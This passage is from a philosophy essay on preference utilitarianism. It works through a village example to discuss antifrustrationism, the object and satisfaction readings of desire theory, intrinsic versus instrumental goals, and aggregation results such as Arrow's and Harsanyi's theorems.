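| Road | 9 | −13 |
| Park | 12 | −10 |
| Park, plus the purple tree and Ben's new wish for it | 32 | −10 |
| Clinic, after a drug removes Ben's wish for a walk | 10 | 0 |

The purple tree is the best investment the village could make if only fulfilment counts, but it is worthless if only frustration counts. Counting only frustration also gives a perfect score to drugging Ben until he no longer wants his walk and then building the clinic. Antifrustrationism therefore rules out the second step of Zinke's machine but leaves a reason for the first. Under Heathwood's formula, which adds satisfied desires and subtracts frustrated ones, both steps improve the score.

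If frustration is all that counts, antifrustrationism also has the bleak consequence that a person with a rich life and a single lasting disappointment does worse than someone who never wanted anything. Cases in which people gain a new taste are less damaging to the view. If Ben learned to love the cello and could hear it every week, most of us would say that he had gained something. Fehige's supporters can reply that Ben already wanted to enjoy himself, and that the cello is a new way to fulfil that goal. The purple tree doesn't fulfil any goal he had before, which may be why it seems so pointless.

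### Is the satisfaction valuable, or the thing wanted?

Zinke and Fehige both ask how much good it does to satisfy a preference. In *Value Based on Preferences*, Rabinowicz and Österberg (1996) address the prior question of what has value when a preference is satisfied. For example, someone might want a rainforest to survive for its own sake. Jan Österberg defends the satisfaction reading, on which the value lies in that person getting what they want. Wlodek Rabinowicz defends the object reading, on which the forest's survival is valuable because people want it.

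In a shorter Swedish essay, *Värde grundat på preferens*, Rabinowicz (1996) connects each of the two readings with a different picture of an impartial person. One is a spectator, who wishes everyone well without wanting what they want. The other is a participant, who identifies with each person in turn and takes on their goals. For example, a participant who takes on Ben's goal comes to want a green place to walk.

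Rabinowicz argues that the object reading fits better with what motivates people. Someone who is purely curious about the theory of relativity wants to understand it, and may not care at all about having one more satisfied desire. On the satisfaction reading, only the satisfaction has value, and Rabinowicz finds it hard to see why getting what we want should be so valuable if everything we want is worthless.

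McNaughton and Garrard (1996) raise a similar doubt about Österberg's spectator. They ask why someone who has stepped back from people's projects, and is no longer moved by them, should care whether the projects succeed. They suggest that the utilitarian concern for welfare, combined with the desire-fulfilment theory, is a simpler basis for the satisfaction reading.

Choosing between the object and satisfaction readings of the desire-satisfaction theory may make no difference to how well off anyone is. Van Weelden (2018), in *On Two Interpretations of the Desire-Satisfaction Theory of Prudential Value*, gives the example of Evangeline, who wants to meet the actor William Shatner. On the object reading, the meeting is good for her, while on the satisfaction reading, the combination of wanting the meeting and getting it is good for her. She can be equally well off on both, but Van Weelden prefers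 the object reading because the meeting is what she cares about.

The readings do give different answers if people's goals change. Suppose a timber company could put something in the water that made everybody indifferent to the rainforest, and then cut the forest down. On the satisfaction reading, felling it would frustrate nobody, because nobody would still want the forest. On Rabinowicz's object reading, value depends on what people actually want now, including what they want for situations in which they would have stopped caring. If they want the forest to survive even then, the company would destroy something valuable by felling it.

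Ben wants a green place to walk, not a match between his wishes and the village. A hypnotist who creates that match by changing his wishes therefore gives him nothing he wanted. This seems to be the justification for putting actual goals first that Zinke could not find.

But the object reading may no longer be a form of utilitarianism. McNaughton and Garrard object that on this reading a world without preferences could be valuable if people in the actual world want one. van Roojen (1996) adds that, depending on what we actually want, it could require anti-utilitarian choices in situations where people want something else. Rabinowicz admits that the priority of actual goals over merely possible ones may be a brute fact that no further argument can support.

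The object reading also has a problem with goals that change over time. If the village hypnotises Ben, his new goals will be as actual as his old ones. To condemn the hypnotist, a defender of the reading has to add that the goals people have before the change take precedence. That rule would mean that pop stardom was still what mattered for Zinke's teenager long after she had become a contented painter.

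### Goals that have adapted to circumstances

These disagreements matter for adaptive preferences, the goals people have adjusted to what they can get. For example, a girl may badly want to learn to read but live in a village that doesn't allow girls to go to school. After a few years she stops thinking about reading, and at thirty she wants a well-run house and has one.

If we count fulfilled goals, she is doing well. A campaign to persuade girls that they don't want to read could then do as much good as a school, for less money. Counting only frustration doesn't help her either, because giving up her wish removed a frustration, even though her new goal adds nothing. On the object reading, if at eight she wanted to read regardless of what she might want later, the village would at least have had a reason to teach her then, even if it expected her to stop caring.

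The object reading helps her less at thirty. Van Weelden discusses someone who wants humans to colonise Mars but loses interest before they do. On the most natural version of the object reading, the colony is still good for that person when it comes. But Van Weelden sees no difficulty in adding the condition that the person must still want it then. With that condition, learning to read would not be good in itself for the woman, because she no longer wants it.

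A common response is to ask what she would want if she were well informed and had thought about it carefully. Rabinowicz allows this correction, which can be combined with either reading. If she would want to read once she understood what she was missing, her current lack of interest doesn't settle the matter. Van Roojen suggests a version of the object reading on which a person's good consists of the things they would want in good conditions for judging their own welfare. The woman's good then depends on her own informed goals, not on what the rest of us happen to want.

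However, informed goals can also be adaptive. A runner who loses a leg may know exactly what running was like and, after long thought, care only about swimming. It would be perverse to ignore this new goal and keep judging the runner's life by running. The woman may be just as sincere and, after reflection, just as settled in her goals, but other people kept her from school. A preference utilitarian who considers only how well her life matches her goals cannot take this into account.

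## Must a chain of instrumental goals end in something wanted for itself?

Ana wants the road so that her child can get care, and she may want the care only so that the child recovers. If only intrinsic goals earn points, the village can't give Ana's goals any points until it finds one she wants for its own sake. Most goal-based theories assume that such a goal exists.

In *Concerning Moral Sentiment*, Hume imagines asking a man why he exercises. The man says he exercises to stay healthy and wants to be healthy because sickness is painful, but he can't give a reason for hating pain. Or he may say that he needs his health to work, works to earn money, and wants money for the pleasure it buys, and the questions have to stop there too. Hume concludes that one thing can't always be the reason for wanting another, so something must be desirable on its own account.

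Aristotle had used a similar argument about two thousand years earlier. Aristotle, in the *Nicomachean Ethics*, observes that bridle-making serves riding, and riding serves military strategy. If we chose everything for the sake of something else, the chain would never stop, and our desire would be "empty and vain". Applied to one person's goals, the argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The person wants something.
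2. They want each thing for its own sake, for the sake of something else they want, or both.
3. A chain of things wanted only for the sake of other things cannot go on forever.
4. Such a chain cannot return to a goal that is already in it.
5. So the person wants at least one thing for its own sake.

Premise 2 includes "or both" because an end can also be a means. According to Aristotle, we choose honour and pleasure for themselves, since we would choose them even if nothing resulted from them, but we also choose them for the sake of happiness.

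Aristotle seems to want a stronger conclusion, that there is a single end for which we do everything. Critics have long accused him of a fallacy. *The Alleged Fallacy in Nicomachean Ethics I.2*, which defends him, gives the usual comparison with roads, which all end somewhere but don't necessarily all end in the same place. *Aristotle on the Best Good* (Vranas, 2005) also defends him. On this reading, Aristotle assumes both that we want everything for the sake of a single end and that there is an end we don't want for the sake of anything else. These must be the same end, because we want every other goal for the sake of the first. The argument is valid, but we don't need such a strong assumption for the village. Ana can want her child's recovery and her sister's company, each for its own sake.

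Vranas does find a smaller gap in Aristotle's reasoning, which doesn't rule out a circle of instrumental goals. Premise 4 fills the gap, but it needs its own defence.

### Wanting, value and the idea of value

A parallel argument is about what is good rather than what people want. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) starts from the question of why it is good to help people in need. We might answer that helping is good because it meets their needs, and that meeting their needs is good because it brings them pleasure. If each thing gets its goodness from the next, we must eventually reach something good in its own right. The conclusion is that something has intrinsic value, whether or not anybody wants it.

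Wanting something for its own sake doesn't imply that it is good in itself, or the reverse. Someone who collects bottle tops for their own sake has an intrinsic goal, even if bottle tops are worthless. Friendship may be good in itself even if a hermit doesn't want it. Hume accepted that our reasons for wanting things come to an end, but thought they end in human feeling and that we project our feelings onto the things we call good.

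Tanner (2007), in *Intrinsic Value and the Argument from Regress*, concludes that the regress argument shows only that we need the idea of intrinsic value to think about moral value, not that anything has intrinsic value. Similarly, we can't explain why a chess move is good without the idea of winning, but this doesn't show that it matters who wins.

Another regress ends in the value of people rather than in a goal. Ridge's *Why Must We Treat Humanity with Respect?* examines an argument by the philosopher Christine Korsgaard, who asks what makes anyone's ends good. She traces their goodness back to the power of rational choice and concludes that rational nature must have unconditional value. If she is right, we have a reason to respect Ana, but we still don't know whether Ana wants a road or a park.

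A goal-based theory needs the conclusion that people want something for its own sake, because it can't add up the goals of people who don't. It can add up Ana's and Ben's goals without first proving that care or green places are good in themselves.

### Endless chains

Nobody has infinitely many goals in mind. If a person has a hundred goals and wants each only for the sake of another, following the chain long enough must lead back to an earlier goal. So a real person's chain of goals either reaches something wanted for itself or goes in a circle.

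Still, suppose the village clerk tried to write down values for an endless chain in which each goal is worth 0.6 of the next. If the first is worth 6, the second must be worth 10, the third about 16.7 and the eleventh about 990. The clerk could just as well have started with 1 or 600, because there is no last goal to determine the right figure. And if there is any upper limit to how much a person can care about something, the clerk can only start with zero, since any other figure eventually leads past the limit.

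This may be one way to understand Aristotle's remark that desire would be empty, though scholars disagree about what he meant. Coren (2018), in *Making Sense of the Sentence*, says the remark looks false at face value but defends it as a claim about ordinary human lives and psychology. *The Argument for a Final End in Nicomachean Ethics 1. 1-2* (2026) offers a practical reading, on which Aristotle means that it's better for rational people to organise their lives around a final end, and that failing to do so is a defective use of reason. If that is right, he never tried to prove that everyone has such an end.

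### Exercise, health and energy

Suppose Dora, another villager, wants exercise only for her health, health only for the energy it gives her, and energy only so that she can exercise. Each goal is worth a fixed share of the next:

exercise = 0.8 × health

health = 0.5 × energy

energy = 0.5 × exercise

If exercise is worth 10 to her, then energy is worth 5, health 2.5 and exercise 2, which contradicts the starting value. Starting again from 2 gives 0.4, and each further round brings the figure closer to zero. Together, the three equations require the value of exercise to be 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.2 times itself, so it must be zero.

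If the shares multiply to exactly 1, they don't determine how much the goals are worth. Suppose exercise made health certain, health made energy certain and energy made exercise certain, and that none of them could happen otherwise. All three would be worth the same amount, but that amount could be any number.

The clerk has no amount to add to Ana's 10 or Ben's 12 in either case. If the shares multiply to less than 1, Dora's circle contributes nothing. If they multiply to 1, the clerk could make any project win by choosing a large enough number for her.

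None of this proves that circles are impossible. Vranas discusses an attempt to rule them out by the Aristotle scholar Richard Kraut, who attributes to Aristotle the view that when we want one thing for the sake of another, the other is more desirable. In a circle, Dora's exercise would then have to be more desirable than itself. Vranas replies that Aristotle may only have meant "at least as desirable", which permits a circle in which everything is equally desirable, the case in which the shares multiply to 1. A person could also pursue the goals in such a circle from habit, without comparing them. So premise 4 is doubtful as a claim about what people can be like. It seems safer to conclude that a person's goals have a definite weight next to other people's only if that person wants something for its own sake.

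Vranas also reports a reply to the circle by Sarah Broadie and Christopher Rowe. A person in a circle could get everything they desire and still gain nothing they really want, because they want none of it for its own sake. Vranas answers that people may want some of the goals in a circle for themselves as well, and this is surely what most real circles are like. Suppose Dora simply enjoys exercising, and one session is worth 4 to her for that reason. The first equation becomes

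exercise = 4 + 0.8 × health

and now there is one solution. Exercise is worth 5, energy 2.5 and health 1.25. The extra 1 on top of the 4 comes from the further sessions that today's session makes more likely. The village shouldn't add up all three figures, since the worth of her health and energy comes entirely from the exercise she will enjoy later. It should count 4 for each session she actually gets.

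Circles can also run between people, as when two friends each care only about whether the other gets what they want.

### Doubts about the distinction

The American pragmatist John Dewey rejected the search for a fixed list of ends. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, pragmatists like Dewey hold that the world keeps changing, so the solution to one problem becomes the source of another, and an end in one context is a means in another. The village might build a clinic because people are ill, but the clinic attracts young families, and soon the village needs a school. Dewey saw ends and means as a continuum, in which an end is only a temporary stopping point.

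This is a fair description of how plans develop, and it gives the clerk a good reason to ask people again next year. But it doesn't show that ends and means are the same now. Ana wants the road for the sake of the care, and she would happily take the care alone. Some means also never become part of their end. Builders take down the scaffolding when a house is finished, and the owner can love the house without ever having liked the scaffolding.

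Monroe Beardsley went further than Dewey and argued that all value is extrinsic. He denied that if some things are good for the sake of others, something must be good in itself. Even if something did have intrinsic value, he thought, we couldn't know it, so its value could play no part in our reasoning. The encyclopedia's objection is that something could have intrinsic value even if we can't know that it does. That is correct, but it doesn't really answer Beardsley's complaint that the idea is useless. Knowing that some things might be intrinsically valuable would be little help to the clerk without a way to find out which ones are.

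Goal-based theories have a better answer, because they depend on what people want for its own sake rather than on what is intrinsically valuable, and there is ordinary evidence about what people want. We can ask Ben whether he would still want his walk if it did nothing for his health, or watch whether he keeps walking after his doctor says he no longer needs to.

Philosophers also dispute the meaning of "intrinsic". Korsgaard points out that the word has two meanings. Something can be valuable as an end rather than as a means, or its value can come from what it is like in itself rather than from its relations to other things. Philosophers following G. E. Moore had treated these as the same, and Moore proposed testing for intrinsic value by imagining a thing existing entirely alone. The pen Abraham Lincoln used to sign the Emancipation Proclamation is a difficult case for this view. Shelly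 Kagan suggests that the pen may be valuable for its own sake, but if so, this is because of what Lincoln did with it.

Dorsey (2012), in *Can instrumental value be intrinsic?*, challenges the same identification by analysing instrumental value as a disposition, which is a tendency a thing can have even when nothing triggers it. Sugar, for example, is soluble even when dry, because of how its molecules are built. If a thing's usefulness can likewise depend on what the thing is like in itself, then some instrumental value is intrinsic in Moore's sense. Dorsey concludes that Moore's view can't properly separate ends from means.

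If Dorsey is right, we shouldn't sort Ana's goals by asking whether a thing's value comes from its own properties. Penicillin might pass that test even though she wants it only as a cure, so passing is no reason to give it points. For the village's purposes, an intrinsic goal is one that somebody has for its own sake, and Dorsey's argument doesn't affect the distinction between wanting something for its own sake and wanting it as a means.

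### Means that become ends

John Stuart Mill's example in *Utilitarianism* (1863) is money. Money is useful only for what it buys, but some people come to want it for its own sake, and may end up wanting to own it more than to spend it.

Suppose Edith, the village shopkeeper, has a chest of coins. It is worth 6 to her for the medicine it would buy if she fell ill, and another 3 because she likes having it. If the village gave her free medicine for life, the 6 would disappear but the 3 would remain. So the clerk should enter her health as one goal and her pleasure in the coins, or her wish to have them, as another, however that second goal arose. This doesn't count anything twice, and neither would adding a separate goal for Ana if she also enjoyed driving on the road.

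It is harder to tell whether this has happened. Strong feelings are not a reliable sign. In *How Final and Non‑Final Valuing Differ*, Tenen (2022) gives the example of someone whose car breaks down just after a repair. They may slam the hood and scowl at the car, even if they value it only as transport and have another one at home. Being irreplaceable is not a reliable sign either. In another of Tenen's examples, Candace loses a ring that her partner inherited from a grandmother. She cares about the ring only for her partner's sake, yet no other ring could replace it.

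Aristotle's remark about honour suggests a better test, which is to ask whether the person would still choose the thing if nothing resulted from it. If Edith would keep her coins even when she already had everything they could buy, she wants them for themselves. But the test can fail for things people love because they are useful. In another of Tenen's examples, a cyclist values a bike for winning races and also admires its sleek design. Cyclists find the design beautiful because it makes the bike fast, so if the bike stopped working, the admiration might go too. Korsgaard says we value some luxurious instruments "for their own sakes under the condition of their usefulness".

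Conditional goals like the cyclist's fit easily into a ranking of whole outcomes. The cyclist might give a score of 2 to owning a working bike that never wins a race and 0 to owning a broken one. Usefulness is then part of what the cyclist wants, and the 2 still doesn't include the value of winning.

### When people mention only means

Most people don't tell the clerk what they want for its own sake. Ana says "the road", Edith says "lower taxes" and Dora says "a gym". These people presumably have ends that they haven't mentioned, so an empty column doesn't mean the same thing for them as it would for someone whose goals form a circle.

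Decision analysts find these ends by repeating a question much like Hume's. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2010), in *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives*, advise an analyst to ask of each objective on a client's list, "Why is this objective important?" Ana would say that the road leads to the hospital, that the hospital could treat her child and that she wants the child to get well. If the clerk asked why she wanted that, she would probably have no further reason to give. The clerk can then enter the child's recovery and leave out the road, following Keeney's rule against scoring means.

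Asking why someone wants something doesn't always lead to a final goal. Dora's answers would go round in a circle, so the clerk could ask whether she would still exercise if she had all the energy she needed. Asking why also suggests that there ought to be a further reason, so Ben might say that walking is good for his heart when he just likes walking. The clerk can correct for this by asking what he would want if his heart were fine. The clerk also can't classify a goal without asking the person who has it. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008), in *Generating Objectives*, point out that some people want knowledge only because it could get them a pay rise, while others enjoy having it.

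A more serious problem is that people leave goals out altogether. The 2008 paper reports three studies of this, all with business students. Participants first listed every objective that mattered to them in an important decision. They then saw a master list of about thirty possible objectives, ticked those relevant to them and marked which of these matched something they had already written. The other ticked objectives were ones they had missed.

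| Decision | People analysed | Relevant objectives | Already listed | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a full-time MBA | 62 | 13.6 | 6.0 | 7.6 |
| Choosing an executive MBA | 70 | 14.3 | 6.6 | 7.7 |
| Choosing a summer internship | 28 | 14.8 | 6.8 | 7.9 |

On average, people missed slightly more than half of the objectives they later recognised as their own. The internship students did no better than the others, even though they were making the decision at the time and had a week to think about it, with a reminder halfway through.

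The objectives participants missed were often important to them. In the first study, 71% had failed to list at least one of the five they ranked highest, and 10% had missed the most important one. The executive students ranked their objectives a week later, when they were less likely to remember which ones they had thought of themselves. Among them, 79% had missed one of their top five and 35% had missed the most important. The internship students rated the objectives they had missed at 6.8 out of 9 on average, compared with 7.4 for those they had listed.

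Ticking an item is easier than thinking of it, and a list may suggest goals that people didn't already have. Bond and colleagues doubt that participants ticked extra items to look thorough, because they were anonymous and later rated many of those items as very important. The researchers also added an objective that nobody had mentioned, mentoring other employees, to the internship ratings, and it scored only 2.9. This shows that participants weren't rating everything highly, but some of the goals they recognised may still have been new to them. The studies don't show that the missing objectives led to worse decisions, and they don't separate means from ends, so we can't tell how many of them were intrinsic goals.

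The same thing happened in a real company, Seagate Software, which its parent company had put together from about a dozen smaller firms. Keeney interviewed twelve executives for about an hour each about the company's aims, and they could revise their lists afterwards. Their combined list had 39 specific objectives, of which the average executive had mentioned about 14, or 36%. When the managers saw the combined list, they agreed that it represented what the company wanted to achieve.

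The 2010 paper tests ways to help people remember more of their objectives. It doesn't test the repeated "why", but the results are useful to anyone conducting such an interview. In one experiment, 158 business students listed their objectives for choosing a school. Students who first saw four examples later found an average of 10.8 objectives they had missed, compared with 7.9 for students who had no help, so the examples seem to have narrowed their thinking. Students who instead received category headings, such as personal benefits and professional costs, wrote longer lists but still missed an average of 7.9.

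People added more objectives on a second attempt when they believed they had left some out. In an experiment, 295 students choosing internships first listed 6.4 objectives on average. Students who were only asked to review their lists added about half an objective. Those who read that people typically list less than half of their significant objectives on the first try added 2.8, and those who read the same message and were asked for at least nine more added 4.9. Across the experiment, students rated the added objectives about as important as the original ones, at 7.2 and 7.3 out of 9.

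The village clerk could therefore ask everyone to write a list alone, tell them it is probably half finished, and send them back for more before asking why each item matters. The list can be long, because the "why" questions will remove many of the means. But if the clerk can't reach someone again, a means on their form is still evidence of an end. Suppose Ana had left the village for the winter and her form listed only "road, 6". Entering 0 would ignore her child, but keeping the 6 would be a mistake if the hospital has closed, so the clerk would have to guess what she wanted the road for.

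## Can many people's rankings be combined into one?

In the village's table, the park got 12 points, the clinic 10 and the road 9, but we have not yet justified adding one villager's points to another's. Suppose the clerk doesn't trust the points and records only how each person ranks the projects. The obvious way to combine the rankings is then to hold a vote on each pair of projects.

Ana ranks the clinic first, the road second and the park third. Dora ranks the road first, the park second and the clinic third, because she wants to exercise, prefers running on a road to running in a park, and has no use for a clinic. Edith ranks the park first, the clinic second and the road third, because she hopes a park would bring visitors to her shop and thinks her customers would use the road to drive to the city.

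| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Clinic | Road | Park |
| Dora | Road | Park | Clinic |
| Edith | Park | Clinic | Road |

Ana and Edith vote for the clinic over the road, Ana and Dora for the road over the park, and Dora and Edith for the park over the clinic. Each villager has a consistent ranking, but the majority's preferences form a circle. If the village votes on two projects first and then puts the winner up against the third, the third always wins, so whoever sets the order of the votes chooses the project. In *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences*, Brandl and Brandt (2017) trace the problem to Condorcet, who described it in 1785.

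### Arrow's theorem

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that the trouble isn't peculiar to majority voting. He considered every possible rule that takes people's rankings and produces a ranking for the group, and asked for five things:

1. The rule works whatever rankings people have.
2. The group's ranking covers every pair of options and doesn't go in circles. If the group ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, it ranks A at least as high as C.
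3. If everyone prefers A to B, the group prefers A to B. This is the Pareto principle.
4. Nobody is a dictator, whose every preference automatically becomes the group's.
5. The group's ranking of A and B depends only on how people rank A and B. Arrow called this the independence of irrelevant alternatives.

If there are at least three options, no rule meets all five conditions. Majority voting breaks the second. Borda's rule, which gives each person's first choice 2 points, their second 1 and their third 0, breaks the fifth. In the village it produces a tie, with 3 points for each option. But suppose Edith hears something bad about the clinic and moves it to the bottom of her list. The road now has 4 points and the park 3, so the group prefers the road to the park, although nobody has changed how they rank those two.

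*Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (Peitler and Schlag, 2024) argues that the fifth condition combines two demands. One is that a choice among the available options may not depend on what people think of unavailable ones. The other, which Arrow never stated separately, is that the group must use the same ranking whichever options are available. Neither is obviously right. Amartya Sen gave the example of a dinner guest who politely leaves the last apple in the basket, but would take an apple if there were two. A group's idea of a fair choice could similarly depend on which options are available.

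Peitler and Schlag argue against the first demand with an example from the economist David Pearce. Four of five kindergarten children prefer option x to option y, and the fifth prefers y. With only that information, most of us would choose x. We then learn that x gives each of the four children 1,001 toys instead of 1,000, and that the fifth child has a fatal illness that only y would cure. A list of who prefers x to y doesn't include any of this.

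Arrow's rules therefore lack information about strength of preference, but asking people for utilities isn't enough to supply it. Brandl and Brandt report that Arrow's result still holds when everyone's ranking fits expected utility, at least with four or more options. If the group may look only at x and y, each child's utilities show only which of the two is higher. To tell that the gap is small for four of the children, we have to compare it with something else, such as how much each of them wants to stay alive.

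### Harsanyi's theorem

In 1955, John Harsanyi instead took one set of people with one set of rankings and asked what the group's ranking could look like, without requiring a rule that works for every society. He also assumed that people rank lotteries as well as guaranteed outcomes. A lottery is any option with known probabilities, like the road with its 0.6 chance of care.

*Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) sets out a few conditions under which a ranking of lotteries fits expected utility. The ranking must be complete and free of cycles. It must also satisfy independence. For example, someone who prefers the bus to walking must also prefer a coin toss between the bus and staying at home to a coin toss between walking and staying at home. Finally, the ranking must be continuous, so that if someone prefers A to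 B and B to C, some gamble between A and C is better than B and another is worse.

The theorem then says the following. Suppose each person's ranking of lotteries fits expected utility, and so does the group's. Suppose also that whenever everyone is indifferent between two lotteries, the group is indifferent too, a condition known as Pareto indifference. Then there are fixed numbers *a*₁ to *a*ₙ and *b* such that, for every lottery,

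group's utility = *a*₁ × first person's utility + … + *a*ₙ × last person's utility + *b*

The result is surprising because none of the assumptions mentions adding. Peitler and Schlag note that Harsanyi's proof contained a mistake, but later authors have given correct proofs. The idea is easy to follow with two people.

Ana and Ben have the utilities in the village's table, and we add the option of building nothing, which is worth 0 to both of them. If the group's utility is 0 for building nothing, 20 for the clinic and 12 for the park, those three numbers determine its utility for the road.

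To see why, imagine a lottery that builds the clinic with probability 0.6, the park with probability 0.25 and nothing with probability 0.15. It is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 to Ana and 0.25 × 12 = 3 to Ben. The road is also worth 6 to Ana and 3 to Ben, so both are indifferent between the road and the lottery, and the group must be too. Since the group's ranking fits expected utility, the lottery is worth 0.6 × 20 + 0.25 × 12 = 15 to the group. The road must therefore also be worth 15 to the group, which is 2 × 6 + 1 × 3.

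The same argument works for any option worth *x* to Ana and *y* to Ben. A lottery with probability *x*/10 of the clinic and *y*/12 of the park is worth the same to each of them as the option. The lottery is worth 2*x* + *y* to the group, so the option must be too. If those probabilities add up to more than 1, we can first mix the option with building nothing. For example, a coin toss between building both projects and neither is worth 5 to Ana and 6 to Ben, the same as a coin toss between the clinic and the park. The group must then value both projects together at 20 + 12 = 32, which is again 2 × 10 + 12. The constant *b* appears only if the group gives building nothing a utility other than 0.

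So Pareto indifference makes the group's utility depend only on Ana's and Ben's utilities, and expected utility makes that dependence linear. A group that cared only about the worse-off villager would break these rules. It would assign the road a utility of 3, the lower of 6 and 3, and assign 0 to the clinic, the park and doing nothing. It would then prefer the road to the lottery, even though Ana and Ben are both indifferent between them.

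### What the assumptions rule out

Both assumptions have critics. In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond questioned whether a group's ranking should fit expected utility. Suppose two children are equally ill and there is only one dose of medicine. If the group doesn't mind which child gets the dose, expected utility requires it to be just as happy to give the dose to the first child as to toss a coin. Many people think the toss is better because it gives both children a chance.

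Fairness can affect the group's ranking only if it is one of somebody's goals. We could treat a dose won in a fair toss and a dose handed over without one as different outcomes. But if nobody in the village wants fairness for its own sake, everyone is indifferent between the two, and Pareto indifference then requires the group to be indifferent as well.

Pareto indifference similarly prevents the group from favoring equal outcomes. Suppose one coin toss gives Ana and Ben either 10 each or 0 each, and another gives 10 to one of them and 0 to the other. Both tosses are worth 5 to each person, so the group must be indifferent between them, even though Ana and Ben are certain to end up equal under the first and unequal under the second. Greaves notes in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism* that anyone who thinks equality is valuable in itself has a principled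 reason to reject a Pareto condition for risky options.

*Utilitarianism with and without expected utility* points out that continuity has moral content too, because it implies that no good is infinitely more valuable than any other. The theorem doesn't cover the preferences of a villager who wouldn't accept any risk to a child's life, however small, for a pleasant walk. The paper also notes that probabilities have to be objective or agreed. The theorem can fail when people's beliefs differ.

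### Positive weights and equal weights

The theorem allows weights to be zero or negative. A village that always did the opposite of what Ben wanted would still satisfy Pareto indifference, which applies only when everyone is indifferent. Pitis sees this as an advantage, because if everyone except a sociopath is indifferent, the group may want to do the opposite of what the sociopath wants.

To get positive weights, we need the stronger condition that the group must prefer A to B whenever at least one person does and nobody prefers B to A. Suppose Ana is indifferent between the park and building nothing, while Ben prefers the park. The group must then prefer the park, which is possible only if Ben's weight is above zero.

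Even then, the weights may not be unique. In *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015) state the exact condition for uniqueness, which amounts to nobody's utilities being a weighted sum of other people's, plus a constant. Chloe's utilities violate this condition because her only goal is that Ana's goal be fulfilled, so they are a copy of Ana's. Weights of 1 for Ana and 1 for Chloe give the same ranking as 2 and 0, or even 3 and −1, so the theorem doesn't determine how much Chloe counts.

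Equal weights require a further assumption, because the size of a weight depends on the units. If the clerk scores Ana out of 100 instead of 10, her weight drops from 2 to 0.2 and the ranking stays the same. We can write any sum with positive weights as an unweighted sum by choosing the right units. Greaves therefore accepts the criticism that Harsanyi established at most a weighted form of utilitarianism.

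The theorem also covers only one set of rankings at a time. If Ben lost interest in the park and took up swimming, the group could give him a new weight without breaking any of Harsanyi's conditions. One way to prevent this is to add conditions that connect the group's rankings in different situations. The most natural is anonymity, under which the group's ranking stays the same if Ana and Ben swap preferences.

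Peitler and Schlag show that two other sets of conditions are also enough. Both keep expected utility, the stronger Pareto condition and anonymity, but each relaxes a different half of Arrow's independence condition. They call an option comparable if each person is indifferent between it and some lottery over the other options. In the first set, the group's ranking may depend on which options are available, but not on whether a comparable option is available. In the second, the ranking may depend on how people feel about unavailable options, but not on how they feel about comparable ones, provided that these stay comparable.

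Each version leads to exactly one rule, as long as there are enough possible options. In both, we rescale each person's utilities so that their worst option has 0 and their best has 1, and then add them up without weights. In the first version, "worst" and "best" refer to the options on the menu, and in the second to all the options that could have been on it.

In the proof, the weights are equal because the group treats people alike. If each villager has an option that is best for that villager and worst for everybody else, the group must be indifferent between these options. A weighted sum gives them the same score only if all the weights are the same.

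On a scale from 0 to 1, the village's three projects score as follows.

| | Ana | Ben | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Road | 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.85 |
| Park | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The park no longer beats the clinic. Now suppose Ben would like a botanical garden twice as much as the park, while Ana wouldn't care for it. If the garden counts, it scores 1 for Ben, his score for the park falls to 0.5, and the clinic beats the park. The first version counts the garden only if the village could build it now, while the second counts it either way. The second version also gives a sensible result for Pearce's children, because one extra toy is worth almost nothing on a scale that runs down to a child's own death. But making everyone's best option worth 1 is a substantial decision about how to compare people, and it needs its own defence.

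### Getting a sum from Arrow's conditions

Brandl and Brandt derive a sum from a different set of conditions. They keep Arrow's Pareto and independence conditions but drop the requirement that rankings never go in circles. In place of that requirement, they assume continuity, a technical symmetry condition, and a condition that mixing preserves preferences. They also let the group choose mixtures of options, such as lotteries over projects or ways of splitting a budget between them.

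Suppose the rule treats everyone alike and people may rank the basic options in any order. Arrow's remaining conditions then hold only if each person prefers whichever lottery over those options is more likely to give them the option they like better. With at least five basic options, the group's preferences must come from a weighted sum with positive weights, and the weights are equal because the rule treats everyone alike.

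For each pair of options, the group adds up everyone's scores. A person contributes 1 if they prefer the first option, −1 if they prefer the second and 0 if they are indifferent. When the clinic is compared with the road, Ana and Edith contribute 1 each and Dora contributes −1, so the clinic leads by 1. The road leads the park by 1 and the park leads the clinic by 1, so the group's preferences still form a circle. But the village can now choose a lottery that gives each project a one in three chance, and no other option beats that lottery.

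In Brandl and Brandt's example, 100 delegates have to divide a national budget and have four proposals for doing so. Among three of the proposals, majorities prefer the first to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first. The rule mixes these three, giving one a weight of two thirds and the other two one sixth each. The resulting budget is 30% for health, 26.7% for transport, 25% for education and 18.3% for the military.

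This avoids Arrow's theorem, but it leaves out how strongly people prefer one option to another. Ana must be indifferent between the road for certain and a coin toss between the clinic and the park, whether the road gives her child a 0.6 or a 0.01 chance of care. Brandl and Brandt acknowledge that their rule is no more utilitarian than approval voting, in which people tick every candidate they find acceptable. If everyone's ranking must fit expected utility, their conditions also produce approval voting, and that works only if each person sorts the options into just two classes. This approach therefore can't support a goal-based theory in which it matters how much people want things.

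### When people discount the future differently

Harsanyi's sum can also run into trouble over time. Pitis, who is writing about AI systems that serve several people or pursue several objectives, begins with someone who has to choose between work and play every day. A day's play is worth 0.5 and a day's work 0.3. Each day of delay halves the value of play but takes only a tenth off the value of work. Adding the two gives these values:

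| Plan | Value today |
|---|---|
| Play every day | 1.00 |
| Work every day | 3.00 |
| Play today, then work every day | 3.20 |
| Play today and tomorrow, then work every day | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow. But tomorrow the table will look the same, so the best plan will again be to play one more day. The person therefore plays forever, which is the worst of the four plans.

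The two objectives could belong to two people, such as an impatient Dora and a patient Ben. Changing their weights wouldn't remove the problem in general. Pitis proves that if people may discount the future at different rates, no group ranking that doesn't depend on the past can at once fit expected utility, satisfy Pareto indifference, take everyone into account and remain consistent over time.

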